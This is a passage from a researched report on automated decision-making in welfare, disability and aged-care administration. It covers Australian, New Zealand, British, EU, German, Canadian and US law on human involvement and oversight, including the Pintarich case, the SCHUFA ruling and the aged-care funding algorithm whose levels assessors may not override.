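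The Commonwealth Ombudsman considered this approach to compensation unfair. People had to find records from up to three years earlier to dispute a refusal or claim further losses, although the agencies had made the mistake. The department's first letter did not tell them when the cancellation happened.

His August 2025 report made seven recommendations. The department should not resume section 42AF(2) cancellations until its systems complied with the law. It should also make the Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards on fairness, bias and transparency that Parliament had required in 2022. The other five called on both agencies to:

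- set out who checks automated systems when a law changes;
- train staff every year in using discretion;
- keep testing whether the framework complies with the law;
- plan how to find and repair large-scale errors;
- correct automation errors quickly and tell his office about them.

Both agencies accepted these recommendations, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025).

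The December report added eight more recommendations, covering fairer compensation, fuller provider records, letters that give reasons, clearer routes for complaints, and closer supervision of providers, whose decisions Services Australia and the department often overturned. The most useful recommendation for designing a decision process is that people in the Penalty Zone should ideally have five days to reconnect or give a reason before the system suspends their payment. The department accepted the recommendations that concerned it, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

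The government set aside $44 million for repairs and compensation. *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (The Point, 2026) says most of it will pay for human decision-makers who consider individual circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (August 2026), the department's secretary, Duggan, said that section 42AF(2) penalties would stay paused until safeguards were in place, and that the government had committed to human involvement in key parts of the process.

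The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations resumed two other powers on 26 October 2026: cancellations under section 42AM and suspensions for refusing work. It expects to resume the rest in early 2027. It consulted on a draft Digital Protections Framework in September 2026, more than four years after Parliament required one. It has begun inviting people to claim compensation, using its data to find those likely to be eligible.

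### Setting a care budget

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds supports that are "reasonable and necessary" for a disabled person. The agency that runs the scheme decides what meets that test by weighing value for money, how well a support works, and what family and friends can provide. Suppose a man's mother lifts him into bed every night. A record may correctly list her as an available carer, but a planner still has to judge whether she can go on lifting him for another year, and two competent planners might disagree about that.

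A budget that looks generous can still be adverse if it leaves out the support he most needs, and the agency cannot later help him with a meal he missed. Assessment scores are useful evidence, but they aren't enough to decide what is reasonable. A person should therefore set the budget after hearing from him and, where appropriate, his mother.

Australia has nevertheless widened the power to automate these decisions. The 2026 disability insurance bill lets computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which cover exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The bill passed Parliament on 19 August, according to Asia Insurance Review's *Australia passes major NDIS overhaul* (2026). It is now in force as Act No. 66 of 2026 (Federal Register of Legislation, *National Disability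 Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act*, 2026).

Official descriptions make the power sound narrower. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes computers doing "some administrative tasks", such as processing claims and payments. But the Human Technology Institute (2026), a Sydney research body, told a Senate committee that the provisions would let the agency's chief executive automate a broad range of administrative action, including many types of decision.

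An article from the University of Technology Sydney (2026) warns that the bill would let a computer decide a person's support needs and access to funding. It also objects that the bill requires guidance on automation without specifying what the guidance must contain. Ed Santow, the institute's co-director and a former Human Rights Commissioner, argued that automated decisions would be harder to review.

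The government did add some safeguards. The chief executive must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. Seven days gives people some warning but little time to test or challenge a system. An independent reviewer must also examine the changes in 2029. The review must cover matters including access to the scheme, participants' outcomes and appeal rights, but automation is not listed separately.

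The Senate's amendments also strengthened the right to be heard about debts. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the agency must explain why a debt exists and give the participant 28 days to respond. It must then notify the participant whether it intends to recover the money, and explain any decision to do so.

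It is unclear how much automation disabled people will face in practice. The agency has promised that trained staff will always approve plans, but an internal briefing seen by The Guardian suggested that computers would generate plans that staff could not amend, according to Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS*. If both are right, the staff who approve a plan will be unable to correct a bad one.

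The risk has already appeared in aged care, where a mandatory tool has classified older people's funding since November 2025, using data that human assessors collect. The assessors could not override it. A Senate inquiry heard that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a private member's bill to protect assessors' judgement, but the lower house had not passed the bill when iTnews reported on it.

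Other proposals would restrict automation across the federal government. The Attorney-General is preparing a general framework for automated decisions. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill that is still before Parliament. It would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, according to the machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026).

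### The case for automating, and New Zealand's bill

New Zealand's government argues for wider automation in welfare. *Improving welfare system efficiency* (New Zealand Government, 2026) reports that the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill passed its third reading on 29 May 2026. The social development ministry makes millions of decisions a year, many of them straightforward, and the minister, Louise Upston, says unnecessary manual work delays clients. She expects automation to make decisions more consistent, reduce errors and avoidable debts, and give case managers more time with people.

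These benefits are substantial. A late payment can do as much harm as a wrong one, and a fixed rule treats shy and confident claimants alike. The Australian cancellations also show that people can decide poorly, since so much depended on the interview. But consistency is valuable only if the rule is right and the system has the relevant facts. For example, a system that collects no information about homelessness will overlook it in every case.

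The Green Party's *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival* (2026) argues that a computer cannot weigh what a family needs this week or what will happen if the ministry declines to help. The party says the bill lets the ministry automate "any and all decisions on benefits". Upston says the ministry will automate only straightforward decisions that need no discretion, and that the bill requires it to manage bias, be transparent and keep appropriate human oversight.

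These claims could both be true if the Act grants a broad power and the ministry intends to use it narrowly. An auditor should therefore look for the limit in the Act itself, because a later minister can change a policy more easily than a statute. (The Greens' statement, also dated 29 May, says the bill was due for its first reading that day. Both dates can be right if Parliament took all the stages together.)

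### Sorting by kind or by stakes

In Germany, whether a person must take a decision depends mainly on the kind of decision. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. This test is easy to apply and follows the wording of the law. If a legislature changes "must" to "may", the authority has to go back to having a person take the decision, however small the amount at stake.

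Most German social benefits come instead under section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, which allows full automation where there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also take account of important facts that the person supplies and the automated process would miss. This is more flexible than section 35a, but it works only if the system can recognise an unusual case. Software that reads only the tick boxes, for example, will miss a hardship explained in a free-text box.

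Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds most federal departments, bases the requirement for a human decision on a system's likely impact. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire that places it at one of four impact levels. These range from level I, for little or no impact with brief and reversible effects, to level IV, for very high impact with irreversible and lasting effects. Systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. The directive covers simple rules-based software as well as machine learning.

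This lets a department spend staff time where mistakes do the most damage, but the benefit depends heavily on how the department rates the harm. Level II is for moderate effects that are likely to be reversible and short-term. A department might place a four-week benefit cancellation there because the gap is short and the department can repay the money, but the effects could last much longer for someone with no savings. The assessment should start from the finances of the people affected.

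The United States federal government also bases its requirements on the stakes of a decision, but only for AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, calls an AI use "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to critical government services. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, arrange suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Officials can waive some of these requirements in particular cases. The memorandum does not require a person to make every high-impact decision.

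It treats a system as potentially high-impact even if a person oversees it, so an agency cannot avoid the safeguards by requiring a person to sign off. But its definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so the safeguards would not cover income averaging or the Australian cancellation software.

The three approaches would therefore have treated the Australian cancellations differently. Section 35a would have required a human decision as soon as the Act said "may". Canada's directive would have required one only if the department had rated the impact as high, and the American memorandum would probably not have applied at all. An agency designing its own rule can combine the German and Canadian tests by requiring a human decision wherever there is discretion *or* serious harm is likely. (British and EU data protection law adds a separate test, which turns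 on whether a person was meaningfully involved.)

### Choosing whom to investigate

Selecting which cases to review has consequences both for the people selected and for those left out. The people selected may wait longer for money, have to find documents or attend an interview, and feel accused of fraud even if an official clears them. Those left out may keep receiving the wrong amount. Agencies often still treat selection systems as low-risk because an official makes the decision later.

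Britain's Department for Work and Pensions trialled and later adopted a machine-learning model that flags requests for Universal Credit advances that may be fraudulent. These advances are loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. Staff then decide the flagged requests. In its fairness analysis of February 2024, the department found statistically significant differences in how the model selected people by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It said it had no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because a person always made the final decision.

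That reassurance doesn't address the harm of being selected. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 claimants, 20 of whom have made false claims. A model selects 200 people from the first group, including 15 who made false claims, and 50 from the second, including five who did. Even if officials decide every selected case correctly, they will have investigated 185 innocent people in the first group and only 45 in the second. They will also find three times as many false claims in the first group, although the true numbers are equal. If the agency trains its next model on those results, the imbalance may grow.

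To detect the imbalance, the agency also needs to investigate a random sample of cases, preferably without telling staff which ones are random, and compare the results between groups. It should measure how long innocent people wait, since a three-week delay matters even when the eventual decision is right.

In South Africa, automated checks went further and excluded people from a benefit. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays adults with little or no income a small monthly sum, which was R370 at the time of the court case. People had to apply online, and the social security agency checked them against government databases and their bank accounts. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled for two campaign groups that had challenged the rules, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants. The government sought leave to appeal.

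The court objected to the online-only process, which shut out people without a phone, data or the skills to use them. It also found fault with the checks, because the databases could be out of date and the bank check could treat almost any deposit as income. If a woman's brother sent her R700 for a funeral, the bank data would correctly show the deposit but not whether she had an income, which was the legal question.

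Applicants could appeal, but the rules barred new evidence. The woman could not submit a letter from her brother to explain the R700, so the appeal body would review the same misleading bank record.

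## What the law counts as human involvement

Suppose an officer in a benefits office approves 60 recommendations an hour. She can reject any of them, but her screen shows only "grant" or "refuse", with nothing about the claimant. Every decision carries her name. Under British and EU data protection law, the claimant's rights depend on whether the officer took a meaningful part in the decision. Australian courts have had to consider the more basic question of whether anyone made a decision at all.

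### The British rules since February 2026

The UK GDPR is the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after Brexit. Its old Article 22 generally barred organisations from taking solely automated decisions with serious effects on people, with exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions authorised by law. On 5 February 2026, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which do not apply to decisions taken before that date. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

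Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or likely behaviour.

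If a decision is both solely automated and significant, and uses personal data, Article 22C requires the authority to have four safeguards in place. It must:

- give the person information about the decision;
- let them make representations about it;
- let them obtain human intervention;
- let them contest it.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, covers each safeguard for automated decision-making (ADM) in its draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). Under the draft, an authority must give people information about the particular decision, so a general privacy notice is not enough. A refused claimant should learn which factors counted and whether data from another organisation influenced the result. The authority must act on a challenge within a month, but can take up to three months if the request is complex or the person has made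 several.

"Human involvement" happens before a decision takes effect and determines whether the decision is solely automated, whereas "human intervention" happens afterwards, when the person affected asks for a review. An authority with an excellent appeals team may therefore still be taking solely automated decisions. The reviewing official needs the original facts, any new evidence and the power to change the result.

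Ministers can make regulations under Article 22D declaring that a particular arrangement does or does not count as meaningful involvement, but Parliament has to approve them. An auditor should check for such regulations before relying on the article alone.

Public Law Project, a British legal charity, opposed the change while the bill was before Parliament. It argued that people would lose the right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where the decision used especially sensitive data. That is a fair description of the new law. People can use the safeguards to respond to a solely automated decision, but in most cases they no longer have a right to avoid one.

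What counts as a "decision" is also somewhat uncertain. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) excludes systems that only apply a rule a person has already set, such as a shop's payment terminal that rejects certain cards. A benefits agency might argue that its rule-based software is also excluded, which could put even a British copy of Robodebt outside the safeguards. That argument would be risky because Article 22A contains no exception for simple rules, and the ICO's examples of decisions with legal effects include working out how much tax someone owes.

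### What makes involvement meaningful

The Act leaves "meaningful" undefined. In its draft guidance the ICO lists five things that the person involved should do or have, and expects them in every decision:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
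- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO does not treat this list as complete. It adds that the involvement must come before the authority applies the decision to the person, and that the authority should record what the human did. Entering the data does not count as involvement, and neither does designing the system, because the designer never sees the individual case. Spot checks are not enough either. If an agency checks 200 letters out of 10,000, the other 9,800 decisions have had no human involvement.

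Most of the employers the ICO spoke to about recruitment believed their software only supported decisions, because a manager made the final selection. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* includes a case study in which a tool rates each job candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can read everyone's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores, but in practice she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Under these criteria, the ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated.

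This manager failed the test because she didn't use the information, training and authority she had. An auditor who examined only her permissions and training record would have passed her. The same process also produced human decisions for some candidates and automated ones for others. If benefits officers also read the likely grants and skim the likely refusals, the people who lose most will get the least human attention.

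The regulator has held this general view for years. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) quotes it as warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The regulator also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system. Routine agreement proves little by itself, because a careful reviewer of a good system will agree with it most of the time. The authority needs other evidence of assessment, such as notes of what the reviewer looked at.

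Another part of section 80 supports a demanding reading. Parliament set a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence them. A "refuse" button that nobody uses would probably be enough to keep a decision out of that category. Parliament used different words for everyone else, so a benefits agency will find it hard to argue that the mere chance to refuse is meaningful involvement.

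The five criteria are still provisional. ICO (2026) consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the regulator had indicated that it would publish the final version that summer. It evidently missed that target, because the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still describes its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The previous guidance remains available until the regulator finalises the new one, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). (Recent publications use the regulator's new name, the Information Commission.)

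The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Mondaq does not expect to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account where relevant. Until the code takes effect, an agency writing its own procedure should base it on Article 22A and use the draft criteria as the best available guide to how the regulator will apply that article.

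### The stricter rule for sensitive data

Data protection law gives extra protection to "special category" data, which covers health, racial or ethnic origin, religious and political beliefs, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Article 22B prohibits solely automated significant decisions that rely even partly on such data unless one of two conditions is met. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to all the processing on which the decision is based. The second is that the processing serves a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

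Many welfare and care decisions involve health data, so this rule matters more to public services than to most businesses. Consent is a doubtful basis for these decisions because it must be freely given, and a claimant who would lose a disability payment by refusing has little freedom. Authorities are therefore more likely to rely on legal authorisation.

The ICO interprets legal authorisation broadly in *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026). A statutory or common-law power to perform a task may be enough, even if Parliament did not mention automation, as long as automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to perform the task. The authority must also meet one of 23 listed public interest conditions and be able to show why its approach is reasonable.

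The rule can apply even where a system has no field marked "health". Suppose a fraud model infers from regular payments to a clinic that a claimant is ill, and treats her differently as a result. The ICO would count that inference as special category data, however uncertain it was.

A mistake about human involvement is especially serious in these cases. An agency that wrongly believes its officers are meaningfully involved in decisions based on ordinary data will have failed to provide the four safeguards. If the decisions use health data and neither condition applies, the agency had no right to make them by computer alone.

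### The EU rule and the SCHUFA score

The EU has kept the original Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and EU or national laws that authorise the decision and protect the person's interests. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this right as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person has not objected.

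Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* describes the British reforms, including new freedom to reuse personal data for AI, as the most material divergence from the EU GDPR since Brexit. For a public body, the difference is whether it needs a law permitting the automated decision. A British council may let software decide housing applications from income and address alone, as long as it provides the safeguards. A council in an EU country would normally need such a law, for example the German provisions on automated administrative decisions.

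The court's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21) extended Article 22 to some scores that an organisation produces for someone else to use. SCHUFA is a German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached that score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

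If the court had accepted this, the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. It did not say exactly how strong the reliance must be, but it noted that, on the evidence before it, a poor score led the lender to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

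The ruling should worry a welfare agency that buys risk scores from a contractor. The case concerned contracts, but Article 22 also covers other decisions, so a court could well apply the same reasoning to benefits. The agency can get an early indication of its risk by counting how often its officials reach the result that a bad score suggests. If the agency calculates the scores itself, there is no third party, and a court would look directly at what its own officials contributed. The ruling does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

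### Oversight duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems whether or not a person takes the final decision. The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes some uses in immigration and asylum.

Article 14 requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override a result and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep the automatic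 logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

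Like the American memorandum on AI, the Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exclusion, so agencies in the EU need to check each system against both laws.

### The rights that stop when a person takes part

The four British safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions. Huq points out that they stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved, even if an AI recommendation materially influenced the result.

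Suppose an authority refuses two people a grant after the same program gives both a poor score. It refuses Amira automatically, with no person involved, so it must tell her which factors counted and let her ask for a person to reconsider. An officer reads Ben's file for ten minutes, agrees with the score and refuses him. Ben has probably had a fairer hearing, but Article 22C doesn't entitle him to any information about the decision, and he may never learn that a score existed.

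He can still ask for a copy of his personal data, appeal if the scheme allows it, and ask a court to review the decision. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that other laws impose human review and transparency duties on many automated processes outside Article 22. But these duties vary between services, and a claimant has to know which apply.

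The gap gives authorities a reason to involve a person just enough to avoid the safeguards, and leaves claimants unable to tell whether an authority has done this. An authority can remove most of the problem by offering the same explanation and route of challenge to everyone whose case involved a scoring system. The law allows this, and the authority would no longer need to argue about which decisions had enough human involvement.

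### The duty to ask whether the system is reliable

Ben's best legal argument may come from a 1970s dispute about grammar schools. The council in Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives, but a newly elected council decided to keep them. It then had to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers were threatening not to help. The education secretary concluded that the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

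The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock asked whether he had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them. An official is in a similar position if they know that a program has marked Ben's claim as high risk but have never asked how often such marks are wrong.

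Huq's advice to look into the tool as well as the claim is based on this case. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision-making*, a law firm's note for councils, similarly warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where its key inputs came from or how good they are.

Courts place firm limits on the duty to inquire. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that the authority decides how far to inquire. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, even if another inquiry would have been sensible. The missing information must be so important that the decision was irrational without it. The Court of Appeal added in *Balajigari* (2019) that having the relevant information becomes more important as the authority's discretion widens. The duty should therefore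 have more force when an authority decides a care budget than when it makes a payment with fixed conditions.

Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests that courts look more closely when AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate. He argues that if an authority relies heavily on a recommendation, information about the system's reliability may become central to a rational decision, so a court can require more inquiry without adopting a new threshold.

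The difference would matter if the authority had made only a weak inquiry. Suppose it bought Ben's scoring tool based on a sales document claiming 95% accuracy and never tested it on local claimants. A judge applying the ordinary standard might accept that a reasonable council could rely on the supplier's figure, while a judge applying Craig's could ask whether the figure held for people like Ben. Courts would have to do less under Huq's approach, and it is more likely to succeed soon, but they could end up accepting the weak inquiries that Craig has identified.

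It is still unclear how judges will apply these principles to an official working with an AI tool. Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, gave a lecture on how far judicial review is currently suited to scrutinising AI and automated decisions (Sales (2025)). People are also unlikely to challenge a decision if they do not know that a score influenced it. An authority should record, before anyone brings a claim, what it asked about a system, when it asked, and what answers it received.

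### Whether an Australian decision needs a mental process

*Struggling to combat the code* (Sinclair, 2025) examines whether administrative decisions require human cognition. The leading Australian case on this question is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), in which a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter and lost.

Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. A tax officer entered information into a template system, which produced a letter bearing a deputy commissioner's name. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, which it said included the interest. Mr Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then told him that he still owed interest and that the letter had been a mistake.

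Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. In their view, a decision generally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but no official had concluded that the tax office would give up the rest of the interest, so the tax office had made no decision. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought it unfair for an agency to disown what looked like its decision by pointing to what an officer had been thinking, and observed that computers were increasingly making complex decisions without human thought. The High Court declined to hear an appeal.

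Oddly, a British claimant may gain rights by showing that no person was meaningfully involved, while Mr Pintarich lost the benefit of a favourable letter because no person had made up their mind. If other agencies could use the same argument, people could not safely rely on any computer-written letter.

Parliament can prevent this with a deeming law, such as section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act, under which an authorised program's decision counts as the secretary's. Nobody has to show that a mental process lay behind the decision, and the person affected can appeal as if the secretary had made it personally. This can help claimants, because the agency cannot argue that a favourable result was only a printout.

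A deeming law determines whose decision it is, but like an official's signature, it cannot make an unlawful debt lawful. An auditor should also check that the agency made the necessary arrangement for that program. Without one, the deeming law may not apply, and the agency faces the same problem as in *Pintarich*.

Australia has no general federal law that defines meaningful human involvement. In July 2026 the government announced a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies, but it is still a proposal. Its value for sign-off will depend on whether it covers officials who approve a computer's recommendation. If it applies only when a computer makes the final decision, agencies could avoid it by having an official sign off. It should also cover rule-based software, which caused both the Robodebt debts and the unlawful benefit cancellations.

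### Sixty approvals an hour

Under the British test, the officer who approves 60 recommendations an hour is probably not meaningfully involved. She has the authority to change the outcome and may be well trained, but she cannot take the relevant data into account because she never sees it. She has about a minute for each case, but even ten minutes with the same screen would not help, because she could still only guess whether to refuse a recommendation.

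Her agency would therefore be taking solely automated decisions and would owe the four safeguards to every claimant, including those whose claims she grants, since a grant also has a legal effect. If the recommendations draw on health records, the agency must also meet one of the conditions for special category data. If it has been treating her as the decision-maker, it may have broken the law with every approval since 5 February 2026.

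In an EU country, the agency would need a law authorising the decisions, unless it could rely on consent or a contract. If an outside company supplied the recommendations and the officer almost always followed them, the company's output might itself count as the decision under the SCHUFA ruling. If the system uses AI, the agency would also have difficulty complying with the AI Act from December 2027, because an officer who sees only "grant" or "refuse" can hardly interpret the system's output or know when to override it.

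An Australian court might well find that the officer had made a decision. *Pintarich* requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion, and choosing to press "approve" is arguably enough. The claimant could still argue that the officer had not properly considered the case. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration* (2017), the Full Federal Court overturned two visa decisions because the minister had spent at most 43 minutes on both and could not have properly considered the material. The High Court has since warned judges against using this kind of argument to substitute their own view of the merits. But an officer who has seen no evidence is in a weaker position than the minister was.

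Suppose the agency adds a link to each claimant's file, and the officer opens ten of the 60 files. If she reads those ten properly and is prepared to change the result, those decisions may count as human in Britain. The other 50 would remain solely automated, even though her name, her powers and the button she pressed were the same in all 60. The agency would need to record which files she opened and what she considered in order to tell which claimants were entitled to the safeguards.

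## Giving the reviewer information, time and authority

A reviewer needs authority, information and time together, because a shortage of one can make the other two useless. The officer who approves 60 recommendations an hour has authority but no evidence. Australia's aged-care assessors have evidence, because they interview the older person, run clinical tests and record the answers, but they have to accept the funding level that the software produces.

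### How an interview becomes a funding level

Support at Home, the Australian government program that helps older people stay in their own homes, began on 1 November 2025. It has eight funding levels, worth between A$10,731 and A$78,106 a year according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An error of one level can change a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

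The assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), the mandatory tool for classifying older people since that November. The IAT contains 11 clinically validated tests, and the assessor uses the ones the case requires. An algorithm then processes the answers in three layers. *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, describes these layers. The first covers what the person can do, the second covers how well their current help meets their needs, and the third covers "compounding factors", complications that make someone harder to support than others with similar abilities and help.

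Suppose a man of 84 cannot cook or shower alone. The first layer records both problems. The second accounts for the fact that his daughter cooks for him but nobody helps him shower. The third might add something if his memory is failing and he needs reminding at every step. The algorithm then places him at one of the eight levels, in a separate home support program, or outside ongoing home support. A second algorithm sets his priority, which affects how long he waits for the money.

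The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but not the third, which consists of regression equations (formulas that give each factor a weight). In October 2025 an official wrote in an internal email that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". That may be true of how the developers built it, but experts outside the department could not check the equations because they had not seen them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, nearly a year after the algorithm began setting people's funding.

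### An override button that assessors may not use

Assessors expected to have more say. A May 2025 guide for the assessment workforce let them accept or adjust the tool's results, and the software had override buttons (HelloCare, 2025). Yet a Senate inquiry heard that the government had decided to remove this power about a year before the guide, in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, which came out in May 2024, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

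Just before the program launched, the department prepared to tell assessment organisations about the change by phone. According to its talking points, assessors could override the result only to recommend residential care or a short-term service, such as end-of-life care. For ongoing home support, they had to accept the algorithm's level, so they could not move someone from level 3 to level 4. There was no exception for First Nations people, although assessors could choose culturally appropriate tests.

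The override button remained on the screen for the permitted cases. Assessors who press it must give a reason, and the department planned to monitor its use and raise any improper overrides with the assessor's employer as part of managing the contract. The department promised a "supportive and educational approach". But ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* puts the five-year assessment contracts at $1.5 billion, and an organisation that depends on one has a reason to discourage overrides.

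An assessment delegate, an official with power to decide under section 78 of the Aged Care Act, formally makes each classification decision. But the department interprets section 81-10 of the Rules as prescribing the level once the answers have been entered. The delegate's sign-off therefore attaches an official's name to the decision without checking the result. In response to a question from Senator David Pocock about the assessors' purpose, the inquiry heard that their role was to run the algorithm.

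Assessors still influence the outcome through the answers they record, which can give them an incentive to record false ones. Suppose the 84-year-old can shower safely on some days and not on others, and his assessor thinks level 3 is too low. She cannot change the level, but she might get a higher one by recording that he can never shower alone. He may then receive the right amount of help on the basis of a false record, and the department will not learn of the fault in its formula. If she could override the level openly, the original answers and her disagreement would both be on file.

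The department later decided to let assessors edit an assessment after finishing it. An expert quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* called this inefficient and said it avoided deeper questions about the tool. Delegates can also request a correction within 42 days if they find a mistake. These measures help when an answer is wrong, but not when every answer is correct and the person's level is still too low. In The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, the independent MP Monique Ryan says the department has "missed the point" by blaming assessors for inappropriate results. Her criticism is fair when the fault lies in the formula, because assessors cannot correct it.

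### Is consistency a good enough reason?

The department's case for the ban is that people with similar needs should get similar funding. Two assessors can judge the same person differently, and a persuasive family might talk one into a higher level. The budget is also limited. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a machine-written summary of an ABC story. If assessors raised levels freely, some of those people might wait longer.

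However, the algorithm treats people as similar if they give similar answers, which is fair only if the questions capture what matters. To establish this, according to the article in the Hindustan Times, developers would ideally assess a large number of people, see what care each needed, and check whether the services they received led to good outcomes. There is no public evidence that anyone did so. Instead, experts estimated the support a person would need from the assessment answers. The article also warns that the error rates of the 11 tests compound when the tool combines them, and that the algorithm may systematically award less than experts would.

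The department points to a 2023 trial that collected 22,002 assessments. It hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data, but the review gives little support for removing the override. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough for a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it affect funding, and said the review did not cover whether the system performed well enough to replace the human decision-maker.

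The trial also produced few results for some conditions. Assessors used the depression scale and two incontinence scales in under 3% of cases each, or fewer than about 660 people. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most participants did not meet the criteria for those tests. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves little evidence about the people who did meet them. The department has since used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the algorithm, which should help with the small numbers. But more assessments won't show whether the resulting levels are right unless someone compares those levels with the care people turn out to need.

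The department could keep decisions consistent without banning overrides. It could require written reasons when assessors override a level, compare how often each does so, and have a second clinician examine the outliers. An assessor who raises 40% of levels while her colleagues raise 5% may be too generous. But if all of them raise the level for people with the same neurological disease, the formula probably gives that disease too little weight.

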